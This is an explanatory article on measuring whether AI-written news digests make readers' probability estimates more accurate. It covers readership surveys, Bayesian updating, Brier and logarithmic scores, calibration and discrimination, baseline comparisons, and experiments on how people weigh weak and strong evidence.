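# Measuring whether AI news digests move readers' beliefs in the right direction

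## What does it mean for a news digest to move beliefs in the right direction?

An AI news digest is an AI-written summary of recent news. It may condense one article or a whole day's events, and some digests also suggest how much the news should change the reader's mind, with anything from "this makes a rate cut more likely" to an exact probability. Reading a digest can change what a person expects to happen. To find out whether the change made those expectations more accurate, a researcher has to know what the reader believed before and after reading, and what happened.

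### The products and their readers

Chatbot companies have offered daily briefings since 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented a feature that did research unprompted and delivered updates based on a user's chats, feedback and calendar. OpenAI has since decided to drop the feature, and its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, directs users to scheduled tasks, which can produce a daily briefing on whatever interests them. People on the free plan can have three such tasks, each running at most once a day (OpenAI, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 2026). Google made the Daily Brief in its Gemini app free in the United States in September 2026. It is a news digest only in a loose sense, since it draws up a morning list of to-dos and priorities from the user's mail, calendar and other apps (Li, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*, 2026). The web browsers Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's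 Comet offer a simpler feature that summarizes the news article open on the screen.

The broadest figures on readership come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a survey in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a Nieman Lab article by one of the survey's authors, summarizes the main results. On average, 20% of respondents had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the last week. This is the closest figure to a count of digest readers, but it is rough because people could report only the summaries they recognized as AI-made. Many more, 57%, had seen AI answers or summaries in a search engine, though these aren't limited to news. Far fewer people deliberately go to an AI system for news. In the six countries with earlier data, 9% do,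 up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

American figures look similar. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026 in which 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before, while 65% never did and 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. Yet 77% see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The trend seems different in another large survey, the Digital News Report 2026. According to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, that survey found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide but did not rise in the UK or the US. The two American results can both be true, because Pew counts people who ask a chatbot about the news once a month and a weekly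 measure may not.

Most people who read an AI news summary probably came across it while doing something else. Those who do use AI for news mostly trust it (72% in the nine-country survey, according to Simon), but reliability is seldom why people use AI in general. In the survey, 64% of respondents gave speed and ease as a main reason, and 21% said they got more reliable information. Readers who want speed are presumably less likely to open the sources and check them.

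### Informing, shifting and improving

A digest can inform its readers, so that they know employers added few jobs last month. It can also shift their beliefs, so that someone who gave an interest-rate cut a 30% chance now gives it 46%. And it can make their beliefs more accurate, meaning that over many such questions their probabilities are closer to the actual outcomes. These effects often occur together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

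One test of how well a digest informs readers is to check its summaries against the source articles. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) collected 1,000 articles from each of fifteen outlets, spread evenly across the political left, center and right. It obtained summaries of 13,777 of them from Chrome, Edge and Comet, and found the 41,331 summaries broadly accurate, with less political bias and less negative emotion than the originals. Yet Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Summarizing a page that is already open is easier than answering an open question, which may explain some of the difference. But even if every summary were perfectly accurate, checking it against the source would establish only that a reader could learn the right facts from it, not what the reader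 would then expect to happen.

Wording alone can change what readers believe. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) gives the example of a company's financial result, which a summary might present as an earnings surprise, a regulatory risk or a passing market fluctuation. Each version can be faithful to the individual facts, but each would leave an investor with different expectations for next year.

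It is easy to measure how far a digest shifts readers' beliefs and to mistake that shift for improvement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs when they receive AI recommendations, uses movement toward the recommendation as its main measure. (A DGP is a data-generating process, the hidden rule that produces the outcomes.) This is a sensible measure of influence, but the same shift scores just as high when the recommendation is wrong. A digest that moved all its readers ten points toward a false conclusion would score very well, while one that rightly left their beliefs unchanged would score zero.

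### A rate cut, worked through

Some vocabulary from probability makes the difference between shifting and improving exact, and one invented example will supply all of it.

The question is whether the central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. It has a deadline and a clear answer, so after the meeting it becomes a *resolved question*, one whose outcome is known. The deadline matters because a probability means little without a time frame. One commenter made this complaint about *The Base Rate Times*, a site that presents the news through prediction markets (markets where people bet on events, so that prices can serve as probabilities), pointing out that Vladimir Putin is about twice as likely to lose power over two years as over one.

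Before reading, our reader gives the cut a 30% probability, which is called the *prior*. A good source for a prior is the *base rate*, how often events of the same kind happen. If the bank has cut at three in ten comparable meetings, 30% is a sound start. We can also write this belief as *odds*, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Here the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

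The reader then opens a digest and finds a story about weak jobs data with the label "evidence of strength 2." The strength is a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable this news is if the cut is coming than if it is not. Perhaps data this weak turn up before 60% of cuts and before 30% of the meetings where the bank leaves rates alone. Dividing 60 by 30 gives 2. The rule for updating, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is a single multiplication:

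posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 0.43 × 2 = 0.86

The *posterior* is the reader's probability after reading. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, so the reader's posterior should be 0.86 / 1.86, or about 46%.

You can check the formula by counting. Out of 100 such meetings, 30 end in a cut and 70 do not. Weak data come before 18 of the 30 cuts (60%) and 21 of the 70 other meetings (30%). That makes 39 meetings with weak data, and 18 of them (46%) end in a cut.

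Doubling the odds is different from doubling the probability, which would have taken our reader to 60% and a reader who began at 80% to an impossible 160%. Evidence of the same strength also moves people by different amounts depending on where they start. Doubling the odds adds 16 points for a reader who starts at 30%, but only two for a reader who starts at 2%.

The ratio of 2 applies only to a reader who has not yet taken the jobs data into account. If our reader saw the figures yesterday and settled on 30% with them in mind, the correct ratio today is 1 and the reader's belief should stay at 30%. Two articles about the same jobs report also don't combine to give a ratio of 4. We can multiply the ratios only if, once we fix whether the cut is coming, one piece of news does not make the other any more likely, and two articles about the same report fail that test completely.

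### A direction, a target or a strength

A digest could turn the jobs story into advice in at least three ways. It might give a direction ("a cut is now more likely"), a target ("a cut is now about 55% likely") or a strength ("this doubles the odds of a cut"). Below is what three readers would believe after following each kind of advice exactly.

| Reader's prior | Direction: "more likely" | Target: "about 55%" | Strength: "doubles the odds" |
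|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | anywhere above 10% | 55% | 18% |
| 30% | anywhere above 30% | 55% | 46% |
| 80% | anywhere above 80% | 55% | 89% |

The direction in which a belief should move is hard to get wrong, but it doesn't help a reader much because it leaves out how far to move. A reader can move in the right direction and end up with a worse belief than before. Suppose a reader thinks an event is 30% likely and the best estimate is 46%. Moving to 31% and moving to 90% are both in the right direction, but 90% is 44 points from the best estimate, while 30% was only 16 points away.

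A target has a different problem, because it is a posterior and so depends on somebody's prior. A target of 55% and a strength of 2 imply a prior of about 38%. For a reader who started at 38%, the target and the strength give the same answer. For the reader at 80%, they point in opposite directions. Weak jobs data favor a cut, so this reader's odds should double from 4:1 to 8:1, which is 89%. The target instead takes the reader down to 55%, which would be the right response to news more than three times as probable without a cut as with one. Even a reader who goes only halfway to the target, to about 68%, has moved the wrong way on the jobs data.

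*Announcing The Prediction Post* introduced a daily newsletter that gives readers targets by pairing headlines with prediction markets on related questions. A market price can reflect what many well-informed people know, so a reader at 80% who learns that such people say 55% may have good reason to lower their estimate. But that reader would be responding to the disagreement, not to the jobs data. A target given alone combines the effects of the disagreement and the data, and the reader can't separate them.

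One drawback of a strength is that it leaves the reader's prior alone, even when that prior is bad. Suppose the reader at 80% had no good grounds for that belief, and the best estimate was 30% before the jobs data and 46% after. Following the strength, the reader correctly updates from 80% to 89%, but is now 43 points from the best estimate of 46%, up from 34. The target would have brought this reader within nine points of it. Which works better depends on whether the reader's prior is better than the one behind the digest, and a publisher with thousands of readers can't know that for each of them. Printing both the strength and the target, clearly labeled, seems to us an easy remedy, provided people can use two numbers at once.

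Someone must also estimate how strong the evidence is. *Signal or Noise*, a small anonymous website, shows one way to do this openly. It gives each top story a prior based on its source's reputation, adjusts the prior with likelihood ratios for features such as specific detail or sensational language, and publishes the arithmetic. But the result is the probability that the story is credible, and even a perfectly credible story about jobs may be weak evidence about interest rates. Someone forecasting interest rates needs the story's likelihood ratio for interest rates.

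### Why one outcome settles nothing

Suppose our reader goes from 30% to 46%, and the bank then leaves rates alone. That doesn't show that the digest misled the reader, because a probability of 46% already allows for no cut in 54 cases out of 100. More often than not, a reader who makes exactly the right update here will look worse afterwards than someone who ignored the news. A cut wouldn't prove that the update was right either, since the person who looked best would be someone who had jumped to 95%, perhaps after misreading the story.

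We can judge whether the update helped only over many cases. Suppose readers said 46% on each of 100 questions after reading a digest, and all the questions have since resolved. If about 46 of the events happened, the readers were well *calibrated* at that level, meaning that their stated probability matched how often the events happened. If only 30 happened, they would have done better to stay at 30%.

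The number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference being measured. With ten questions, chance alone will typically move the share of events that happen up or down by about 16 percentage points, the whole difference between 30% and 46%. With 100 questions, chance typically moves it by about five points, so that difference begins to be distinguishable from chance. Readers will give many different probabilities, not 46% every time, so researchers pool the answers with a measure such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome.

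The questions also have to be about separate events. A hundred differently worded questions about the same rate decision provide little more evidence than one, because a single announcement resolves them all. The questions also need to include plenty of events that did not happen. If "yes" is usually the right answer, a digest that makes everything sound more likely will appear to improve its readers' beliefs, even if it only makes them say "yes" more often.

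## How is a change in belief scored once the outcome is known?

On a single question, with a stated probability *p* and an outcome *o* that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the formula is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The reader's score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 means complete certainty in the wrong answer every time, and a reader who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 whatever happens. The reader in the rate-cut example, who started at 30%, would score 0.49 on that question if the bank cut rates and 0.09 if it did not.

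*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Brier's version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Some researchers still use that scale, so two published Brier scores can differ by a factor of two only because of the scale. Brier worried that forecasters would forecast whatever scored well instead of what they expected, and an experimenter who pays readers for accuracy has the same worry.

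### Why honest answers score best

Let *t* be the true chance of the event. Nobody observes *t* for a single event. It stands for how often such events happen among cases that look the same on the information available. The event happens with chance *t*, which costs the reader (1 − p)², and fails to happen with chance 1 − t, which costs p². On average the reader can expect

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

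*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a design for testing AI forecasters against prediction markets, uses this calculation to prove that the score rewards honesty. The first term, (p − t)², is zero when p equals t and positive otherwise, and the second, t(1 − t), doesn't depend on the answer. A reader who believes the chance is 30% therefore expects a score of 0.21 from answering 30%, 0.25 from answering 10% and 0.30 from answering 0%.

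A score is *strictly proper* if stating one's real belief is the only way to get the best expected result. Some natural scores fail this test. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against one of them, the linear score, which in a yes-or-no case equals the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A reader who believes 30% would expect a score of 0.58 from answering 30% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) but 0.70 from answering 0%, so the linear score rewards exaggeration.

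The success rate, the share of questions on which the reader was on the right side of 50%, has a different weakness, which is that 51% and 99% earn the same credit. Readers can't improve their score by lying about their beliefs, but lying doesn't always lower it either. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI forecasters that were each on the right side in 97 of 126 prediction-market questions, yet their Brier scores differed, at 0.147 and 0.160.

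The main alternative to the Brier score is the *logarithmic score*, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to what happened, so lower is again better. The reader at 30% gets 1.20 if the bank cuts and 0.36 if it doesn't. The expected score is

−t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p)

and its slope as *p* changes is (p − t) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative while *p* is below *t* and positive once *p* is above it, so the lowest point is at p = t. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too.

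Both proofs assume that the forecast does not affect *t*. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies what happens when the forecast itself changes the outcome. In one of its examples, an adviser estimates the chance of a good result from each of two actions, and a decision-maker takes the one with the higher estimate. The true chances are 50% for the first action and 25% for the second. If the adviser is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser falsely puts the first action at 20%, the decision-maker takes the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to 0.19.

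Questions whose outcomes a digest can influence are a poor basis for scoring it. For example, a digest that tells millions of people a particular bank is likely to fail could contribute to the failure, whereas one reader's private guess about interest rates won't influence the central bank.

### The accuracy gain

To score a change in belief, a researcher scores the reader twice and subtracts. With prior *p*, posterior *q* and outcome *o*, the *accuracy gain* is

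accuracy gain = (p − o)² − (q − o)²

A positive gain means the reader ended up closer to what happened. Our reader's estimate of the chance of a rate cut rose from 30% to 46%. If the bank cuts rates, the gain is 0.49 − 0.29 = +0.20. If it leaves them unchanged, the gain is 0.09 − 0.21 = −0.12.

Subtracting the two expected Brier scores removes the term t(1 − t), which is the same before and after, and leaves

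expected gain = (p − t)² − (q − t)²

If 46% is the right probability given the jobs data, the reader's expected gain is 0.16² − 0, or about 0.026. The expected score before reading was 0.274, but 0.248 of that is the term t(1 − t), which no reader could reduce with this information, so 0.026 is the most the reader could gain. Small numbers are therefore to be expected in the results of a forecasting study, and an average improvement of 0.02 may well be a large one.

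The gain on a single question also varies a great deal. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov score AI forecasters with a measure they call Alpha, which has the same form as the accuracy gain but uses a market price in place of the reader's prior. They show that its standard deviation on one question is 2 × |q − p| × √(t(1 − t)). For our reader this is 0.16, about six times the expected gain. By the same formula, larger updates produce noisier gains, and a reader whose belief doesn't change always has a gain of zero.

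### Moving the right way and too far

Suppose a reader gives an event a 30% chance, the true chance is 40%, and a digest makes the event sound more likely. The expected gains below are for some of the probabilities the reader might give after reading the digest.

| Posterior | Change in points | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | −0.03 |
| 35% | +5 | +0.0075 |
| 40% | +10 | +0.01 |
| 50% | +20 | 0 |
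| 60% | +30 | −0.03 |
| 90% | +60 | −0.24 |

A reader who moves from 30% to 60% when the true probability is 40% has moved in the right direction but *overshot*, and loses 0.03 in expectation, since 0.10² − 0.20² = −0.03. Moving ten points in the wrong direction, to 20%, loses the same amount, because 20% and 60% are both 20 points from the true probability.

Rearranging the formula gives a simple test for when an update helps:

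expected gain = 2(q − p)(t − m), where m is the midpoint between p and q

A change in belief helps if the true chance is closer to the new belief than to the old one. For the reader who went from 30% to 60%, the change helped if the true chance was above the midpoint, 45%. A reader can therefore move up to twice as far as the evidence warrants before the update does harm.

A reader who moves half the correct distance gets three quarters of the possible gain, as the row for 35% shows. A reader who stops anywhere short of the true chance can't lose in expectation, but one who goes past it can lose many times the possible gain. For example, moving three times the correct distance loses three times what the perfect update would have gained. A digest with dramatic wording can therefore do more harm by moving readers too far than by moving them too little.

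### Why counting right directions misleads

A digest can move its readers toward what happened on 85% of questions and still make every reader less accurate overall. Counting how often readers moved in the right direction would be simpler, but it would miss this loss of accuracy.

For example, readers might correctly give each of 100 events a 15% chance, then all move to 1% after reading a digest that makes the events seem almost impossible. About 85 of the events don't happen, and on each of those the readers have moved toward the outcome and gain 0.022. About 15 do happen, and the readers lose 0.258 on each. The gains total 1.90 and the losses 3.86, so the readers lose about 0.02 per question, as the formula predicts (0 − 0.14² = −0.0196).

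If beliefs are scored by counting moves in the right direction, a downward move counts as right whenever the event doesn't happen, however far the reader moves and whether or not the news justified it. For any event with less than an even chance, a digest therefore gets the best expected count by pushing every reader down. The count is also unfair to good warnings. Suppose a reader correctly goes from 2% to 10% after reading about a troubled bank. The bank survives nine times out of ten, and the reader then seems to have moved the wrong way, although the expected gain from the move is positive, at 0.0064.

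*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), like *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measures influence. It sorts changes in belief by how they relate to the AI's stance. Participants did not change their belief in 22.1% of cases. Comparing their beliefs with the AI's stance can't show whether they were stubborn or sensible, because that depends on what was true. A researcher could compute the accuracy gain from the same kind of experiment with a prior, a posterior and an outcome for each case.

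### How the logarithmic score treats extreme answers

The same answer gets the best expected score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, but the two rules can rank a pair of wrong answers differently. The logarithmic rule also penalizes some errors much more heavily. If the true probability is 15%, a digest that moves readers from 15% to 1% raises their expected Brier score from 0.128 to 0.147, an increase of 15%, and their expected logarithmic score from 0.42 to 0.70, an increase of 65%.

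The Brier score and the logarithmic score can rank the same two forecasts in opposite orders. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) considers forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a 10% chance. The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125 (lower is better). Jewson considers this ranking clearly wrong, because the 0% forecast rules out an event that happens one time in ten, while the 25% forecast is only somewhat too high. The logarithmic score gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty the first time the event happens. The two scores still disagree if the low forecast is 1%, which avoids infinite penalties. The Brier score ranks it above 25%, but its expected logarithmic score is worse, at 0.47 against 0.40.

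Jewson's conclusion that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score seems too strong. He also writes that the likelihood, on which the logarithmic score is based, is higher for the 25% forecast in every sample. This isn't quite right, because in about a third of samples of ten such events, none of them happens and the 0% forecast has the higher likelihood.

The decisions people base on forecasts help explain the disagreement. Suppose people will act on a forecast, for example by buying insurance, only if the probability is above some threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) relates this threshold to the losses from each kind of mistake. A 1% threshold suits someone who loses 1/99 as much from a needless precaution as from being unprepared when the event happens. Gneiting and Raftery explain that, under mild conditions, a proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a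 weighted sum of the losses from bad decisions at every possible threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold *c* the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so the 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as the 50% threshold.

In Jewson's example, a forecast of 0% misleads people with thresholds below 10%, and a forecast of 25% misleads people with thresholds between 10% and 25%. The second range is wider, so the 25% forecast does worse when all thresholds count equally. But the first range contains the people who most need to hear about small risks.

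*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) found that when two forecasts miss the true chance by the same amount in opposite directions, the logarithmic score favors the less extreme one. It therefore penalizes overconfidence more than a similar amount of caution. If the true chance is 40%, forecasts of 20% and 60% have the same expected Brier score, 0.28, but expected logarithmic scores of 0.78 and 0.75, where lower is better. The difference is small here but grows quickly toward 0% and 100%.

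The choice of score is partly a value judgment, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. The Brier score is a reasonable default for a digest covering elections, interest rates and company results, and with it no single answer can ruin an average. The logarithmic score is better for pandemics, wars and bank failures, where the difference between a probability of 0.1% and one of 2% may matter more than anything else in the digest.

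Reporting both scores takes almost no extra work. If a digest improves one and worsens the other, the reason is probably a few very confident answers, which the researcher can then check. Some readers answer 0% or 100%, and one such answer can make the average logarithmic score infinite if it is wrong. Researchers can prevent this by accepting only answers from 1% to 99%, which limits the worst possible logarithmic score on a question to 4.6.

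### Separating calibration from discrimination

A reader's accuracy can improve through better calibration or through a better ability to tell which events will happen. Suppose 20% of the events in a set of questions happen, and a reader answers 50% to every question, for a Brier score of 0.25. After reading a digest, the reader answers 20% to every question, and the score falls to 0.16. This gain of 0.09 is very large for this field, and the reader is now perfectly calibrated, but still can't tell which of the events will happen.

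Brier noted in 1950 that a forecaster gets credit for realizing that a period will be wetter than normal, even without knowing which days are more likely to be wet. In his example, it rained on three days out of ten. Forecasting a 20% chance every day, say from past records, would have scored 0.44 on his scale, where lower is better. Forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19.

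In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the score that keeps the two abilities apart:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, put all the questions that received the same answer into one group. *Miscalibration* is the squared gap between that answer and how often the group's events happened, averaged over the groups with larger groups counting for more. *Discrimination* is the squared gap between how often the group's events happened and how often events happened overall, averaged in the same way. *Uncertainty* is the overall frequency times one minus itself, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. (Meteorologists usually call the first two parts "reliability" and "resolution".)

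The table adds two readers who can distinguish likelier events from less likely ones. Both rate the same 20 of the 100 events as likelier. Twelve of those 20 events happen, compared with 8 of the other 80.

| Answers | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to everything | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 20% to everything | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 60% to the 20, 10% to the rest | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
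| 90% to the 20, 5% to the rest | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The last reader sorts the events just as well as the one above, but gives probabilities that are too extreme. Some of Brier's colleagues did too. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain became steadily more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it rained only about half the time when they put the chance at 80% or more.

For someone judging a news digest, the important difference between calibration and discrimination is that calibration is easy to repair. Zhu and Ebert, writing for weather forecasters, point out that statistical correction can always fix calibration afterwards but can't improve discrimination. A statistician who saw the last reader's record would replace every 90% with 60% and every 5% with 10%, improving the score from 0.14 to 0.12. This kind of correction can't help a reader who gives every question the same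 answer.

A digest could produce the drop from 0.25 to 0.16 with one sentence saying that most of the things people speculate about in the news don't happen. This is useful advice, but it doesn't require daily news, and it works only while most of the events don't happen. On a new set of questions where half of the events happened, a reader who had learned to answer 20% would score 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50%. To get from 0.16 to 0.12, the reader has to learn which events are more likely than others, which is what one would hope to learn from news.

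Since the uncertainty of the questions is the same before and after reading, an accuracy gain is the rise in discrimination plus the fall in miscalibration. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov make the corresponding split for their Alpha score and illustrate it with simulated forecasters. Two of these beat the simulated market by similar amounts, 0.005 and 0.003. The first had better discrimination than the market but slightly worse calibration. The second had hardly better discrimination and owed its lead mostly to calibration. If these were two digests, the first would have given readers more information about which events would happen.

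The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores from different sets of questions incomparable. A reader who gives a 5% chance to each of a set of events that happen 5% of the time scores about 0.05, while one who gives 50% to each of a set of coin flips scores 0.25, even though neither knows more than the other. Gneiting and Raftery consider scores directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same situations.

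Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each part is a difference between Brier scores. Miscalibration, for example, is the reader's score minus the score after the statistician's correction. This makes the split easy to compute, but it can mislead when readers give answers as specific as 37% and 42%. If every answer is different, each group contains one question, and "correcting" the answers means replacing each with the outcome itself, which makes any reader's discrimination look perfect. Researchers reduce this problem by grouping nearby answers, but *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that a split computed from a sample still overstates what recalibration could achieve. With a few dozen questions, the overall gain is more reliable than its parts.

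### What to compare a gain with

Suppose that in a trial, the scores of a digest's readers improve from 0.220 to 0.190, a gain of 0.030. The researcher has also collected other scores on the same questions.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Digest readers, first answer | 0.220 |
| Digest readers, second answer | 0.190 |
| Readers with no digest, first answer | 0.220 |
| Readers with no digest, second answer | 0.212 |
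| The base rate as the answer to every question | 0.200 |
| The AI's own forecast | 0.170 |

People who answer the same question twice may improve simply because they thought about it again or heard something in the meantime. The readers without a digest gained 0.008, so only the remaining 0.022 of the digest readers' gain is attributable to the digest.

Comparing readers with the base rate shows whether their final beliefs were more accurate than a forecast based only on how often such events happen. In this trial, readers began 0.020 worse than that forecast and finished 0.010 better. If their final score had been 0.205, the digest would still have helped them, but printing the base rate would have helped more.

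Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with what one would otherwise use, and says a long-run average is often a poor choice. In his example, a set of summer temperature forecasts for Europe had an average error score of 0.138. The long-run average scored 0.22, but European summers have been getting warmer, and a simple forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.18. Comparing with that forecast instead cuts the apparent improvement by about half. For news, the comparison forecast might be that the bank does what it did last time, or that the government survives another month.

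Scoring the AI's own forecast shows how much information it had to pass on to readers. If the digest contains only a summary, the researcher can ask the AI separately for its probabilities. Here the AI scores 0.170, better than its readers' 0.190, so its forecast held information that did not reach their final answers. The summary may have left that information out, or the readers may have seen it and given it too little weight. If the AI had scored 0.215, the readers would bear little of the blame for a disappointing result.

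When the digest prints the AI's probability, readers can simply copy it. A reader who starts at 0.220 and copies the AI ends with its score of 0.170, an improvement of 0.050 that takes no thought. Readers who rely on their own judgment and finish at 0.190 do 0.020 worse than if they had copied. Readers who finish at 0.165 have added something the AI lacked, perhaps by noticing when it was wrong.

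Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Alpha score uses the market price as its baseline, so a forecaster who repeats that price scores exactly zero. This baseline can be hard to beat. In the test by Chai and colleagues, anyone who had copied the market price would have outperformed every AI agent. For a digest that prints the strength of the evidence instead of a probability, the equivalent baseline is a reader who multiplies their own prior odds by the printed number and makes no further adjustment.

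Readers who copy the AI's forecast with random errors of typically ten points score about 0.01 worse on average than if they copied it exactly, because the expected loss is the square of the typical error. Moving halfway to the AI's forecast can beat the midpoint of the two scores, because the squared error of the average of two forecasts is the average of their squared errors *minus* the square of half the gap between them. If readers in the invented trial typically started 20 points away from the AI, always moving halfway would score 0.185, which is 0.01 below the midpoint of 0.220 and 0.170. The trial's readers scored 0.190, which beats the midpoint of 0.195 but is slightly worse than always moving halfway. Beating the midpoint is therefore no evidence that people know when to trust the AI and when to ignore it.

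These readers captured 60% of the available gain (0.030 out of 0.050), and a press release might report the result that way. Gneiting and Raftery caution that such ratios are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is proper, so forecasters can sometimes improve the ratio by misstating what they believe. The benefit of misstating beliefs shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, and in a large trial the percentage does little harm as a description. Researchers who pay readers for accuracy should base payment on the Brier score itself.

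## How do people weigh news, and does telling them its strength help?

The examples so far used made-up readers who overshot or fell short to illustrate the arithmetic, but real people make both mistakes. Laboratory experiments have mostly found that people change their minds too little in response to new evidence, while the prices of shares and bets move as if people change their minds too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that much of the difference comes from the strength of the evidence, because people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence.

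### Knowing the direction but not the size

Someone who reads that a candidate has gained in a new poll knows that the candidate's chances have risen, but not by how much. A reader with no idea of the size would sensibly treat the poll as news of ordinary strength. But a reader who treats all news this way will overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

Most people have at least a rough idea of how strong a piece of news is. In the model of Augenblick and colleagues, people's guesses about its strength are right on average but imprecise. Because people know this, they settle somewhere between their guess and the strength they would ordinarily expect. The paper proves that, on average, they must then overreact to news below a single threshold of strength and underreact to news above it.

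Strength here means the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, written *S*, and people's beliefs depend on the strength they perceive. With some further assumptions about the shape of their errors, the model gives

average perceived strength = k × S^β

An ideal reader has k = 1 and β = 1. The lower β is, the less people distinguish between weak and strong evidence.

### Cards and basketball

The first experiment used two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. The computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants estimated how likely it was that the card came from each deck. If 60% of one deck and 40% of the other are diamonds, a diamond favors the first deck with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The 500 participants each played 12 rounds, with ratios from about 1.02 to 20, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a bonus.

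Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. But on average they treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The best fit was k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, which gives the following results for someone who starts at 50%.

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct posterior | People's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52% | 54% |
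| 1.5 | 1.56 | 60% | 61% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 67% | 66% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 83% | 78% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95% | 88% |

People overreacted to evidence with a ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to evidence above it. In a second card experiment, with another 500 people and a wider range of priors, the switch came at about 2.1. This helps explain the earlier laboratory results. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) surveyed decades of such experiments and found overwhelming evidence that people infer too little. But the surveyed experiments that showed people a single card or chip of this kind never used a ratio below 1.5, so they left out nearly all the evidence weak enough to cause overreaction.

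Cards are very different from news, so the third experiment asked 500 basketball fans to predict games. The fans saw the score, the time left, which team had the ball, and the leading team's chance of winning, calculated from past games. They then learned whether the next shot went in and gave a new estimate of that chance. A basket can change a team's chance of winning much more near the end of a game than in the first quarter. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times their proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it.

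The estimates from this experiment (k = 0.40, β = 0.41) put the switching point at a ratio of only about 1.24. People slightly overweighted evidence with a ratio of 1.5 when it was a card, treating it as 1.56, and underweighted it when it was a basket, treating it as about 1.32. The model allows for this because what counts as ordinary strength can differ between settings. But it means that researchers cannot apply the card experiment's figure of 1.8 to news and would have to measure the switching point with news stories.

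The same pattern appears where people have more money at stake. Augenblick and colleagues examined over five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and 22 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index, which are in effect bets on the index's future level. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, so the researchers compared how much prices moved with how much uncertainty the movements removed. Prices moved too much early on, when each piece of news revealed little about the final result, and too little near the end. The change came roughly ten trading days before settlement for options, and around the end of the third quarter for basketball, close to where the fans in the experiment switched. These results are less direct than the experiments, because a market price isn't one person's belief and the time remaining is only a proxy for the strength of the news.

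By the rule in the previous section, an update improves expected accuracy unless it goes more than twice as far as the evidence warrants. The average card player overreacted that much only for ratios below about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. Overreacting to one minor story therefore reduces the gain in accuracy but seldom does harm on average. But minor stories arrive every day, and the errors can accumulate. If ten independent stories each have a ratio of 1.1 and all favor the same outcome, a reader who starts at 50% should reach 72%. A reader who makes the average card player's error each time will reach 81%. The error may be smaller if a digest puts all ten on one page, because participants reacted less to several cards together than to one card of the same total strength.

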